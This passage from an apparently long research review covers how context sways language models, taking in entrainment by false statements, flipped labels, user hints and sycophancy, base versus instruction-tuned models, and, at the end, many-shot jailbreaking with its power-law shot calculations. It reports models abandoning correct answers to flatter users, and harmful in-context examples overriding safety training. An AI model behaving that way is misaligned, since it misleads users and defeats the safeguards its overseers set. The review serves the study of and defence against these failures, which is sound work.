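| Counterfactual | 0.97 | 6.50 | −5.53 | 2.10 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Related | 1.62 | 5.71 | −4.09 | 4.93 | 0.55 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant | 6.30 | 2.97 | 3.33 | 10.40 | 4.44 | 5.96 |
| Random | 6.27 | 0.73 | 5.54 | 10.42 | 2.18 | 8.24 |

With a false statement in the context, the smallest model strongly preferred the false answer and the largest slightly preferred the true one. Most of this improvement came from a weaker push. From 111 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the push fell from 6.50 to 1.23, while the margin stayed about the same (0.97 and 1.12). At every size below 13 billion, the models still preferred the false answer on average.

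Pythia models of every size preferred the true answer on average, including the one with 410 million parameters. That model was trained on about as much text as the largest Cerebras-GPT model, so the amount of training text may matter as much as the number of parameters.

Larger models also benefit more from related statements. "The capital of France is Paris" mentions a city that is the wrong answer, but it also shows what kind of answer should follow. Adding it to the context raised the true answer's logit by 1.35 in the smallest model and 3.34 in the largest. Larger models therefore copied "Paris" less and made better use of the sentence as an example.

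The push from random words tripled, but the margin grew by more than 4 logits, so the true answer ended further ahead than before. Kukreja and colleagues describe larger models as worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. That is true of the scores, but on average it did not make these models answer incorrectly.

Part of the increase may also come from logits being more spread out in larger models. As a share of the margin, the push from a random word rose from 12% in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 21% in the largest, while the push from an irrelevant sentence fell from 47% to 43%. In Pythia, the push from an irrelevant sentence was about a fifth of the margin in both the smallest and largest models. Dividing by the margin therefore removes the increase for irrelevant sentences, but not the increase for random words in Cerebras-GPT.

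A similar caution applies to false statements. The researchers report that the wrong answers' scores without context do not change consistently with size. In the counterfactual prompts, however, those scores rose from 3.65 to 6.19, presumably because a larger model has learned that Munich is at least a German city. This rise accounts for about a third of the fall in entrainment. The rest comes from the false answer's score with the statement in context, which fell from 13.35 to 8.49.

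### Filtering and copying

Kukreja and colleagues attribute the opposite signs to two processes that both strengthen with model size. Mechanical copying raises the score of any token that has already appeared, while semantic filtering lowers the score of a token that conflicts with what the model has learned. A random word contains no claim to filter, so only the copying grows with size. A false statement triggers both processes, and in larger models the filtering outweighs the copying.

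This explanation fits the four exponents, whose order follows how much meaning the context carries. But the study measured only outputs and did not look for either process inside the models. Other work has found components that do the copying. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, switching off the 3% to 10% of attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) associated with entrainment made the model answer much as it did with no added context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) identified a smaller set, 2% to 4% of heads, that is involved across many kinds of fact. Switching these off in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly halved entrainment, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

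Those experiments support the copying half of the explanation at one model size. They do not show that filtering is a separate process, or that copying heads become stronger in larger models. A direct test would be to switch off the copying heads in every model in a family and check whether the rise for random words disappears.

Liu and Chu also found a relationship with size that partly conflicts with the scaling laws. In 20 models from four newer families, they measured how much including a sentence in the context raised the probability that the model would reply with that whole sentence. The effect fell with size for opinion statements and for true statements about a different subject, but rose slightly for false statements. For opinion statements, it fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion one (in average log-probability per token).

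The results may conflict because the measures differ. A larger model should initially assign a lower probability to "Tokyo is part of France", which leaves more room for that probability to rise. Even after a bigger increase, the larger model may still be no more likely than a smaller one to repeat the falsehood. Kukreja and colleagues scored only the next word, after a prompt that had already supplied the rest of the sentence.

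Liu and Chu also found that an opinion on one subject in the context raised the probability of opinions on other subjects, including ones absent from the prompt, and that this effect grew with model size in every family. They suggest that small models copy words, while larger ones also pick up topic and style. If so, a test that checks only for repeated words will miss some of the context's influence on a large model.

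### Examples with flipped labels

The best-known result on size in 2023 suggested that larger models were easier to shift. In the flipped-label experiments of *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, each prompt held 16 examples per class for a task such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. The researchers graded answers against the true labels, so a model that normally scored 80% would score 20% if it followed the flipped labels perfectly. With every example label flipped, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The GPT-3 models, the largest of which had about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance.

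That comparison confounds size with training, because text-davinci-002 belonged to a later, instruction-tuned series whose sizes OpenAI had not disclosed. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, give better evidence because they shared their training data and procedure. Small models in the study barely changed their answers when the labels were flipped, while accuracy in the PaLM family fell as low as 31%. But the accuracy of the instruction-tuned PaLM models never fell below random guessing.

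In a second experiment, the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to overcome. Larger models lost less accuracy from the change than small ones and gained more from additional examples. This favours the explanation that larger models learn more from each example over the alternative that they have a weaker prior for the labels' usual meanings.

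Recent small models behave much like the small models of 2023. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified over 92% of film reviews correctly on two datasets. With eight examples whose labels were flipped, it scored 47% and 48%, about what guessing would give. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn inverted labels, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero. That rate is not evidence, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible. Accuracy fell much further with eight flipped examples than with one, so a longer prompt might have pushed it below chance.

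*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from labels to facts. Each of its 3,500 prompts gives worked examples of a false rule from a subject such as physics or history, with wording that hints that the rule is, for instance, somebody's personal theory. The final question asks about the real world. From the 0.6-billion to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, accuracy on a separate test of learning from valid examples rose from 45% to 72%. Among answers to the misleading prompts that matched either the real rule or the false one, the share matching the real rule fell from 27.6% to 24.1%.

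The second change is small, so the claim that larger models are no more resistant is better supported than the claim that they are more easily misled. Removing the examples raised the share of realistic answers by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for removing the sentence that stated the rule.

### Hints, opinions and advice

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) found the opposite result with bare hints in *Too Big to Fool*. They added lines such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" to multiple-choice questions from nine benchmarks, always naming a wrong option. They compared a smaller and a larger instruction-tuned model from each of four families (Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral). In every family, the larger model lost a smaller share of its original accuracy.

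The researchers ran controls to check whether larger models achieved this by ignoring hints. When the hint was true, all the models used it and scored close to 100%. When the prompt told them to choose a wrong answer, the larger models generally complied more often, except in the Gemma pair. The main measure favours models that start out more accurate, since a five-point loss is 6.25% of an original 80% but 8.33% of 60%, but absolute losses also tended to be smaller in larger models. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the larger models favoured the correct answer by a wider margin to begin with or were shifted less by the hints.

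Two studies from 2026 broadly agree. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested how 14 instruction-tuned models responded to right and wrong user opinions, using 42,000 factual questions and 21 ways of wording the opinion. Larger models abandoned correct answers less often, with most of the improvement between 1 and 10 billion parameters and little beyond that. When models started with a wrong answer, a correct suggestion usually helped the larger ones more, but they were no better at finding the right answer when the user suggested a different wrong one.

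Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave each model false claims only about facts it had answered correctly without them. Larger models therefore had no advantage from knowing more of the answers. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models still followed the claims less than smaller ones did. But the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed them at a high rate from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, so size does not help in every family.

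*How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024) is the clearest contrary case. One model argued for an answer to a multiple-choice question, and a second model, the judge, chose among the options. The first model argued for each option in turn, so much of its advice was wrong. Llama 2 chat judges followed the advice in 67% to 71% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 69% to 72% at 13 billion and 92% to 93% at 70 billion, depending on which model wrote it. A more capable adviser made little difference compared with the size of the judge.

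This measure counts following both correct and wrong advice, but following correct advice cannot by itself explain the result. With four options, only a quarter of the advice is correct, so a judge that follows 92% of all advice must follow at least 89% of the wrong advice.

### Why the direction depends on the context

Much of the disagreement comes from the different kinds of context tested. A false statement about Germany's capital contradicts a fact that larger models have learned better, whereas flipped labels contradict a convention about what two words mean, which a prompt may legitimately change. The entrainment prompts also contained less evidence, with a single sentence compared to 16 examples per class in the flipped-label prompts.

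A calculation with invented numbers shows how one model can be harder than another to shift with one example but easier to shift with many. Suppose a small model favours its original answer by a margin of 2 logits and each example reduces that margin by 0.05, while a large model starts with a margin of 5 and loses 0.3 per example. After one example, the margins are 1.95 and 4.7, so the large model still has the larger margin. After 32 examples, they are 0.4 and −4.6, and only the large model has changed its answer. The false rules of Li and colleagues fall between the one-example and many-example cases because they set several consistent examples against known facts. Larger models' better knowledge and better learning from examples may roughly cancel out there. The same reasoning applies to examples of harmful behaviour, which larger models also learn from faster.

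However, the kind of context, an explanation rather than a bare hint, cannot account for Anagnostidis and Bulian's result. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model they tested followed bare recommendations more often (94%) than recommendations with an explanation (87%). On arithmetic problems with random wrong answers, it followed 98% of bare recommendations and only 16% of those with an explanation, apparently because the explanation exposed the error. Anagnostidis and Bulian suspect the training that turned these models into assistants taught the larger ones to agree with users, and they note that newer methods may change that. The later results for Llama 3 are consistent with this view. In instruction-tuned families, then, post-training can hide or reverse the effect of size.

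The scaling laws avoid that problem because they come from base models, but they cover a narrow range. The largest model has 13 billion parameters, both families date from 2023, and each context is a single word or sentence. If the exponent for false statements held at larger sizes, a model 100 times larger would show less than a quarter as much entrainment. The measurements give little support for extrapolating that far, because the decline in Cerebras-GPT had nearly stopped by 2.7 billion parameters and Seo and colleagues found a plateau beyond 10 billion.

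## Base models compared with their instruction-tuned versions

The scaling laws for entrainment describe base models, but most people use models that have also had post-training. To find out what post-training changes, researchers give the same questions and added context to a base model and to the developer's instruction-tuned version of it.

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version shows only the combined effect of all post-training. Most of these comparisons use questions of fact or opinion and include no harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about safety training in particular. The prompts often differ as well. The base model receives plain text to continue, while the tuned version usually receives that text inside chat-message markers, so some of the difference in their answers may come from the format.

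### Thirteen kinds of pressure on 56 models

De Marez and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each prompt offered the true answer to a question and one of five plausible false answers. The researchers ran each prompt with the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any bias toward one position.

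The study kept a question for a given model only if the model preferred the true answer when no pressure was present and produced that answer at least once in 20 free-form attempts. The second requirement removes questions the model got right only by guessing between two options. Although one correct attempt was enough, the median among retained cases was 19, and only 6.6% had just one. Most flips in this study are therefore away from true answers that the model could reliably produce.

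The researchers then added one of 13 pieces of text. Eight endorsed the false answer, and five were controls that described a social situation, such as a user claiming to be a professor, without endorsing any answer. The flip rates below are averaged over all 56 models.

| Added text | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 0.55 |
| A random person endorses it | 0.46 |
| The user believes it, from very unsure to very sure (four levels) | 0.17, 0.24, 0.34, 0.47 |
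| The user offers money for it | 0.33 |
| A majority of people endorse it | 0.21 |
| Five controls | below 0.01 each |

The order was similar in nearly every model. Endorsement by one random person had more than twice the effect of endorsement by a majority, which would be odd if the models were weighing evidence. De Marez and colleagues conclude that the endorsement causes the flips, since social framing alone did almost nothing. But their controls do not single out an answer, so they cannot separate the effect of endorsing an answer from the effect of mentioning it. Separating the two would require a control that names the false answer without endorsing it, like the one Yao and colleagues used.

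De Marez and colleagues compared the models in each pair by their worst-case flip rate, which is the flip rate under whichever text affected the model most. The tuned model had the lower rate in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. The advantage of tuning was statistically clear among pairs above 7 billion parameters (p = 0.006 on a sign test), but there was no reliable difference among smaller pairs (p = 0.77). Where tuning made one of these smaller models worse, it raised the worst-case flip rate by a median of 42 percentage points, compared with a median reduction of 9 points where it helped.

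### Larger margins and similar pushes

For a closer comparison, the researchers used only items that both members of a pair got right without pressure. The flip rate on these was 23.3% for the base models and 16.3% for the tuned ones. The tuned models flipped less because their truth margin was larger, by a median of 10.75 logits. The push toward the false answer was also larger in the tuned models, but only by a median of 2.67 logits.

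Most of the extra push in the tuned models comes from the larger scale of their logits, since their margins were 3.9 times as spread out as those of the base models. In units of each model's own spread, tuning raised the margin by 1.10 and reduced the push by 0.15. Allowing for variation between model pairs, the 95% interval for the change in push runs from a fall of 0.49 to a rise of 0.19. The data therefore don't establish that tuning weakens the push relative to a model's confidence, but a moderate effect is still possible.

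The same gain in margin protected against some kinds of pressure better than others. Tuning cut flips by 9.1 percentage points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 points when the text cited other people, but by only 0.7 points for bribes, which is indistinguishable from zero. Under bribes, tuning prevented 327 of the base models' flips but introduced 301 new ones. The typical answer had moved much further from the boundary, but flips occur among the answers closest to it, where the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

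If confidence protects models from being swayed, making them less overconfident could remove some of that protection. De Marez and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. A model with smaller margins might look better calibrated and no less accurate on ordinary tests, yet change its answer more often when a user disagrees.

It is unclear how far the benefit of instruction tuning extends to other models. The paired analysis has 28,704 observations, but they come from only 87 questions and 23 model pairs. Resampling the questions, which estimates how results would vary if the same models answered similar questions, gives a range of 5.2 to 8.9 points for the reduction in flips. Resampling the pairs, which estimates how results would vary with other models, leaves the overall benefit statistically indistinguishable from zero, because tuning helped some pairs and harmed others. Testing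 more model families might resolve this, but adding thousands of questions would not. Only the protection against being swayed by a user's stated belief held up under both kinds of resampling.

### How size changes the effect of tuning

De Marez and colleagues also compared the smallest and largest models within each family, separately for base and tuned versions. The table gives the median change in logits. A positive number means the larger model was more robust.

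| Change from smallest to largest | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Change due to the push | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Margin under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

The first two rows do not add up exactly to the third because each figure is a separate median. The preference for the truth increased with model size in both versions, but the increase was 2.7 times as large in the tuned models. The push grew slightly with size in base models and shrank in tuned ones.

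Among base models, the larger model had the higher margin under pressure in 81% of comparisons. Flip rates alone would not have shown this improvement, since they hardly correlated with size. There were 716 answers that flipped only in the smaller model and 129 that flipped only in the larger one. Among tuned models, the larger model had the higher margin in 94% of comparisons, and flip rates fell clearly with size.

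The smallest models account for the reversals. In models with up to 2 billion parameters, tuning added little to the margin and increased the push, even when measured relative to the spread of the margins (median increase 0.91). When a simulation gave base and tuned models the same average margins and pushes, about 80% of the interaction between size and tuning disappeared.

In base models, the push grew slightly with size, which conflicts with results from the older Cerebras-GPT and Pythia families, where entrainment by false statements fell steeply with size. The prompts for those older models simply stated the falsehood, while here a person usually vouched for it. A larger base model may be better at detecting a false statement but may also have learned from its training text that people tend to defer to experts. Neither study tested that explanation.

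### Plain statements in the context

Instruction tuning also helps when nothing in the prompt claims that the added text is reliable. Liu and Chu, discussed in the section on model size, also compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on simple facts. They asked questions such as which country Tokyo is in, after either a true statement about something else ("Paris is part of France") or a false one about the subject ("Tokyo is part of France"). Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

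| Model | No context | Unrelated true statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

Instruction tuning cut the average loss of accuracy by 40% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and about two thirds in Mistral. These averages cover the contexts above and one more, which repeated the model's own earlier answer. The Llama pair gives the clearest comparison because both versions start at 79% accuracy.

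Some of the gain from instruction tuning probably comes from a better ability to answer questions. Gemma's base model scored 7.6% after a harmless remark about Paris, far below its score after a falsehood about the subject. A model that only continues text may copy the pattern of the previous sentence without treating the next line as a question, which would look like extreme deference to context.

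Instruction tuning hardly changed entrainment. On average, placing a sentence in the context raised its log-probability per token by 2.42 in Gemma's base model and 2.32 in its tuned one, by 2.11 and 2.14 in Llama's, and by 1.67 and 1.48 in Mistral's. Despite this increase, the tuned models usually gave the right answer. This fits the finding of De Marez and colleagues that tuning works mainly through the margin.

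Liu and Chu report that instruction tuning had mixed effects on answers to opinion questions from the World Values Survey. They checked whether a model took the same side with and without a statement in the context. Averaged over their six conditions, this consistency fell from 77% to 71% after tuning in Gemma, stayed near 73% in Llama and rose from 73% to 80% in Mistral. Gemma's fall came entirely from the conditions in which the context repeated the model's own earlier answer. When the context held a prepared opinion statement, tuning made all three models more consistent on average.

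Gemma's tuned version also lost accuracy on facts, from 80.8% to 53.2%, when its own answer preceded the question. A model's own answer seems unlikely to make it answer differently. The drop may come from the scoring method, which searched for the correct answer as a string of text, because a chat model that has just received the answer may comment on it without repeating it.

### Different wordings of the same falsehood

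In their study of expressions of belief, Du and colleagues took 3,462 facts and expressed a false version of each in 19 ways, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" or "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They then asked whether London is the capital and whether Paris is. A model counted as following the context only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris. The score is the number of such cases divided by the number in which the model consistently followed either the context or its own knowledge.

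Seven pairs remained after exclusions for poor knowledge of the facts. In most of them, the base model followed the false claim at least as often as the tuned one. The clear exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed the context 18.1% more. The wording of the claim could also reverse the result within a pair. The smallest Llama 3 base model was swayed much more easily than its tuned version by claims worded with "definitely" or "might", but much less easily by claims attributed to a source.

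The researchers checked each model's knowledge separately, so a base model and its tuned version may have been tested on different facts. The score also leaves out replies that favour neither answer, which tuning may make more common. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), tuned models from three families rejected a short false statement more often than their base models did. They also more often gave neither the false answer nor the true one, with Gemma going from 0 to 48 such replies. The tuned models were more sceptical only when the falsehood was short and unsupported, so they may be no harder to mislead with a paragraph of plausible evidence.

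### Measures that count any change

Other studies find that tuning increases the effect of context, or find no consistent effect. Many of them count every change in a model's output, including changes unrelated to correctness.

*Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure called susceptibility, which is the mutual information between the context and the model's answer, or how much knowing the context helps to predict the answer. Susceptibility is zero if the model gives the same answer probabilities in every context. A context that lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 51% adds to susceptibility even though the top answer stays the same, and so does a context that helps the model answer correctly.

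The researchers measured two pairs, on questions that offered an answer to confirm (closed) and on questions that left the answer open.

| Model | Closed | Open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning increases susceptibility, but the evidence is weaker than the overall column suggests. The test had equal numbers of open and closed questions, so the overall figure should be midway between the other two, as it roughly is in the other three rows. For the tuned Llama 2 model the midpoint is 0.42, so the reported 0.57 looks like an error. If so, tuning raised susceptibility moderately in Llama 2 and hardly at all in Llama 3, where susceptibility on closed questions fell.

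Susceptibility did not consistently fall with size either. It rose from 0.30 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.34 in the largest, but fell from 0.34 to 0.29 across the GPT-2 family. The questions may explain much of this. Half of them were about people and things the researchers had invented, so a larger model had no extra knowledge to set against the context. Believing the context is also sensible when it is the only source. Only about 3% of the contexts mentioned the subject of the question.

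Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured sensitivity to rewording of the prompt itself, which is a different kind of influence from added text. They took sets of prompts with the same meaning and recorded the model's response to each. They then calculated how much the log-probability of each response changes under the other prompts:

sensitivity = average over pairs of prompts of |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)| / Lⱼ

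Here yⱼ is the response to prompt xⱼ, xᵢ is another wording of that prompt, and Lⱼ is the number of tokens in the response. The formula does not use the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, with the same confidence, gets a perfect score of zero.

The first two results columns below cover layout changes, such as "Question:" instead of "Q:", on the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The last column covers paraphrases of open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. Each cell gives the base model's score, then the tuned model's.

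| Pair | MMLU, layout | BIG-Bench Hard, layout | Alpaca, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12, 0.81 | 0.73, 0.99 | 0.25, 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.11, 1.05 | 0.58, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22, 1.46 | 0.97, 0.54 | 0.24, 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67, 1.50 | 1.03, 1.30 | 0.28, 0.63 |

In all four pairs, tuning changed sensitivity to layout in opposite directions on the two benchmarks, so it is hard to draw a general conclusion about tuning from those results. Tuning consistently raised sensitivity to paraphrases of open-ended requests, though only slightly in Mistral. Model size had no consistent effect. OLMo's 7-billion-parameter base model was nearly twice as sensitive as the 1-billion-parameter one on MMLU when the prompts mixed all kinds of rewording, and the results for Llama 2 depended on the test.

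Chatterjee and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of instruction training by fine-tuning the Llama 2 and Mistral base models only on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, with no training on human preferences. On MMLU layouts, these models were far steadier than the developers' own tuned versions, scoring 0.23 for Llama 2 and 0.67 for Mistral. FLAN contains many multiple-choice questions in many layouts, so the models had practised almost exactly this test. On paraphrases of open-ended requests, the Llama 2 model trained on FLAN scored 0.27, close to the base model's 0.25, while the official chat model scored 0.66. The chat model's extra sensitivity there seems to come from some part of its training other than learning to follow instructions. But the official versions were steadier than the FLAN models in 8 of the 12 comparisons overall, so preference training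 does not always increase sensitivity.

### When the context supports the right answer

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested earlier context that should help a model answer correctly. The models classified nouns one at a time as living or nonliving, with the earlier words and responses still in the context. Each target word appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances. The researchers measured how much the margin for the correct label grew from the first appearance to the fourth.

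In the seven base models, a repeat produced a gain of 5.0 to 6.9 logits, however many words separated the two occurrences. In the eight tuned models, the effect ranged from a gain of 3.8 logits to a loss of 4.1, and in most of them it faded as more words came between the occurrences. The gap between base and tuned models widened with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family.

| Qwen 2.5 | Base | Tuned |
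|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +5.18 | +3.78 |
| 3B | +5.59 | +3.31 |
| 7B | +5.52 | +2.31 |
| 14B | +5.32 | −4.14 |

In a second task, models had to complete a sentence with a word that had completed earlier sentences. Gains were also smaller in tuned models, though none were negative. Ren and Wang then switched off the ten attention heads most associated with attending to earlier appearances of the word. This reduced the Llama 3 base model's gain on the sorting task from 6.89 to 2.62 logits, but the tuned version's gain fell only from 2.05 to 1.97.

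The tuned models may have favored the right label more strongly at the start, leaving less for repetition to add, but that cannot explain why repetition lowered the margin in two of them. Ren and Wang suggest that post-training may teach models to avoid repetition, which is useful when an assistant writes prose but would hurt performance on this test. Whatever the cause, lower contextual influence was not an improvement here, because the context was correct.

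### How far the measures explain the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures, mainly because they differ in whether they depend on logit scale. Suppose half of the contexts give a base model odds of 9 to 1 for "yes" and the other half give odds of 9 to 1 for "no". Its susceptibility is 0.37, using natural logarithms. If tuning doubles every logit, the odds become 81 to 1 in each direction and susceptibility rises to 0.63, but the model still prefers the same answer in every context, so a flip rate would not change. De Marez and colleagues found that tuning spread the margins by far more than a factor of two, so a measure that depends on logit scale can rise while the number of wrong answers falls.

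Chatterjee and colleagues use probability ratios to remove the scale of a model's probabilities, but ratios do not remove this kind of sharpening, since larger logit differences produce larger ratios. The variance measure in *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) has a similar problem. The paper reports that Llama 2's chat version is more sensitive to paraphrase than its base version, measuring sensitivity as the share of variation in a model's answers that comes from differences in wording rather than from chance variation when the same wording is repeated. Post-training tends to make a model give the same answer each time, which can raise this share even when wording matters no more than before. For example, if chance variation falls from 3 units to 1 while variation between wordings stays at 1, the share doubles from 25% to 50%.

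Strict scoring can also exaggerate sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. It traced much of the apparent sensitivity to log-likelihood scoring and to rigid matching that rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference. This affects open-ended replies most, which is also where POSIX found the most consistent rise in sensitivity after tuning.

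But the choice of measure cannot explain all the differences between results. Ren and Wang also used a graded measure in logits, which fell after tuning even though a change of scale alone would have raised it. POSIX used the same formula on two benchmarks and found effects of opposite sign. The type of question matters at least as much as the measure. Tuned models tend to hold on to facts they know against short, unsupported contradictions, but they show no such consistent tendency on invented subjects, open-ended requests or opinions.

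### Facts and opinions at each stage of training

A few developers publish their models after each stage of post-training, so the effects of each stage can be measured separately. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three such series of models. In the first, the user argued for a wrong answer after the model had correctly answered a mathematical or medical question. The second asked the model for an opinion after the user had stated one, and the third scored the model's advice for excessive validation of the user. The percentages below give the rate of sycophancy in the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the final release.

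| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 66, 53, 48, 43 | 78, 61, 64, 68 | 59, 51, 45, 46 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 71, 92, 92, 92 | 72, 80, 82, 94 | 72, 85, 92, 94 |
| Validating the user | 41, 77, 74, 75 | 53, 84, 88, 87 | 48, 75, 74, 74 |

Post-training made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to agree with an opinion or validate the user. All three tests report simple rates, so these opposite effects cannot be due to a difference between graded and yes/no measures. Most of the change had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that developers' choice of examples is more to blame for sycophancy than human raters' preferences. The base models' scores are less certain because the researchers had to discard many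 incoherent replies.

Some evidence from inside the models supports the rise in agreement with opinions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads in a base model and its tuned version, and found that post-training amplified a mechanism already present in the base model. The ten strongest heads carrying a stated opinion had more than twice the effect in the tuned model, while the heads that retrieve the answer were almost unchanged.

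Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about claims in the prompt, using 13 models from five lines of development. Every base model already ranked speakers in the same order as its tuned versions, giving more weight to a professor than to an unreliable speaker. But when the user asked whether the model was sure, without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answers, while every tuned model abandoned more of them. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for Tülu 3 8B when users argued for a specific wrong answer, so even on factual questions the benefit of tuning depends on how the user objects.

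Preference training can also have a large effect, depending on the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement with the user more than doubled in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct during DPO, whereas Yang and colleagues measured rises of only 2 to 4 percentage points at that stage in their tests of OLMo 3 7B. Retraining on only the part of the DPO data that a GPT model had judged produced less than half of the increase, while retraining on only the pairs that contrasted the output of two different models produced a larger increase than the full dataset did. The result depended on how sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was compared with the model that wrote the rejected ones, even when the answers had nothing to do with agreeing with a user.

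## Experiments that strengthen safety training

To separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of post-training, a few researchers have given models more safety training, or a different kind, and then measured how quickly harmful examples in the context undo its effect. In this attack, called many-shot jailbreaking, each example, or "shot", shows an assistant complying with a request that a safe model would refuse. The researchers measure how likely the model then is to comply with the next request.

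### A power law over shots

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) ran the original experiments in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, mostly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. On questions about deception, the model gave harmful answers at most about 1% of the time with up to 8 shots. The rate rose to 6% with 16 shots, 37% with 64 and 73% with 205.

Because such rates reveal little while a behaviour is rare, the researchers also took the probability that the model assigned to a prepared harmful answer, and averaged its negative logarithm over many questions. A score of 0 means that the model is certain to give the answer, 0.69 means a probability of 50%, and 4.6 means 1%. As the number of shots n grew, the score fell along a power law:

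score = C × n^(−α) + K

C is the intercept, which sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start. The exponent α sets how fast the answer becomes more likely as shots are added, and K is a floor that the score approaches. The formula is undefined at n = 0, so C + K is the score after one shot. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Harmless tasks gave curves of the same shape, with the base model behind Claude 2.0 following power laws on six ordinary benchmarks, including trivia and commonsense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that harmful examples work through ordinary in-context learning. If so, it could be difficult to block their effect without damaging in-context learning itself.

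### How the intercept and exponent affect the number of shots

With K = 0, the score reaches a threshold T after

n = (C/T)^(1/α)

shots. Take a yes/no question and set T at 0.69, the point at which the harmful answer has a probability of 50%. Let C be four times as large, which gives a probability of about 6% after one shot, and let α be 0.5. The model then needs 4² = 16 shots. The table shows how different changes in training would alter that number.

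| Change | Shots needed |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Double the intercept C | 64 |
| Halve the exponent α | 256 |
| Raise the floor K from zero to half of T | 64 |
| Raise the floor K to T or above | No number is enough |

Doubling the intercept C is a large change, since it cuts the probability after one shot from 6% to 0.4%. With α = 0.5, it multiplies the number of shots needed to reach the threshold T by four, however far the model starts from the threshold. Halving the exponent α squares the number of shots, so it helps most when the model starts far from the threshold. If C were only 1.5 times T, the model would need about 2 shots. Doubling C would raise that to 9, but halving α would raise it only to 5.

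A higher intercept can still protect a model in practice if the required shots no longer fit in its context window. That protection shrinks as developers lengthen the window, whereas a lower exponent or a high enough floor would remain more effective.

### More safety training raised the intercept

Anil and colleagues fitted the curve at several points during ordinary post-training aimed at making the model helpful, harmless and honest. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, but neither lowered the exponent. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern if safety training changes only the prior odds.

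They then trained models on the attack itself, pairing prompts of up to ten shots with benign answers, and tested them on prompts of up to 30 shots. They fine-tuned one model on about a billion tokens of this data with supervised learning. They trained a smaller member of the Claude 2.0 family with reinforcement learning, replacing the usual harmlessness prompts with these prompts. As before, the intercept rose and the exponent for harmful answers hardly changed.

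Before the supervised training, examples of benign answers made further benign answers more likely. Afterwards they made almost no difference, apparently because the model had learned to give benign answers without examples. Harmful examples kept their effect, so the training had not simply made the model ignore earlier context.

The researchers rescaled the logits of Claude 2.0 to test whether the intercept had risen only because reinforcement learning changed the logits' scale. The best setting lowered the intercept a little, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

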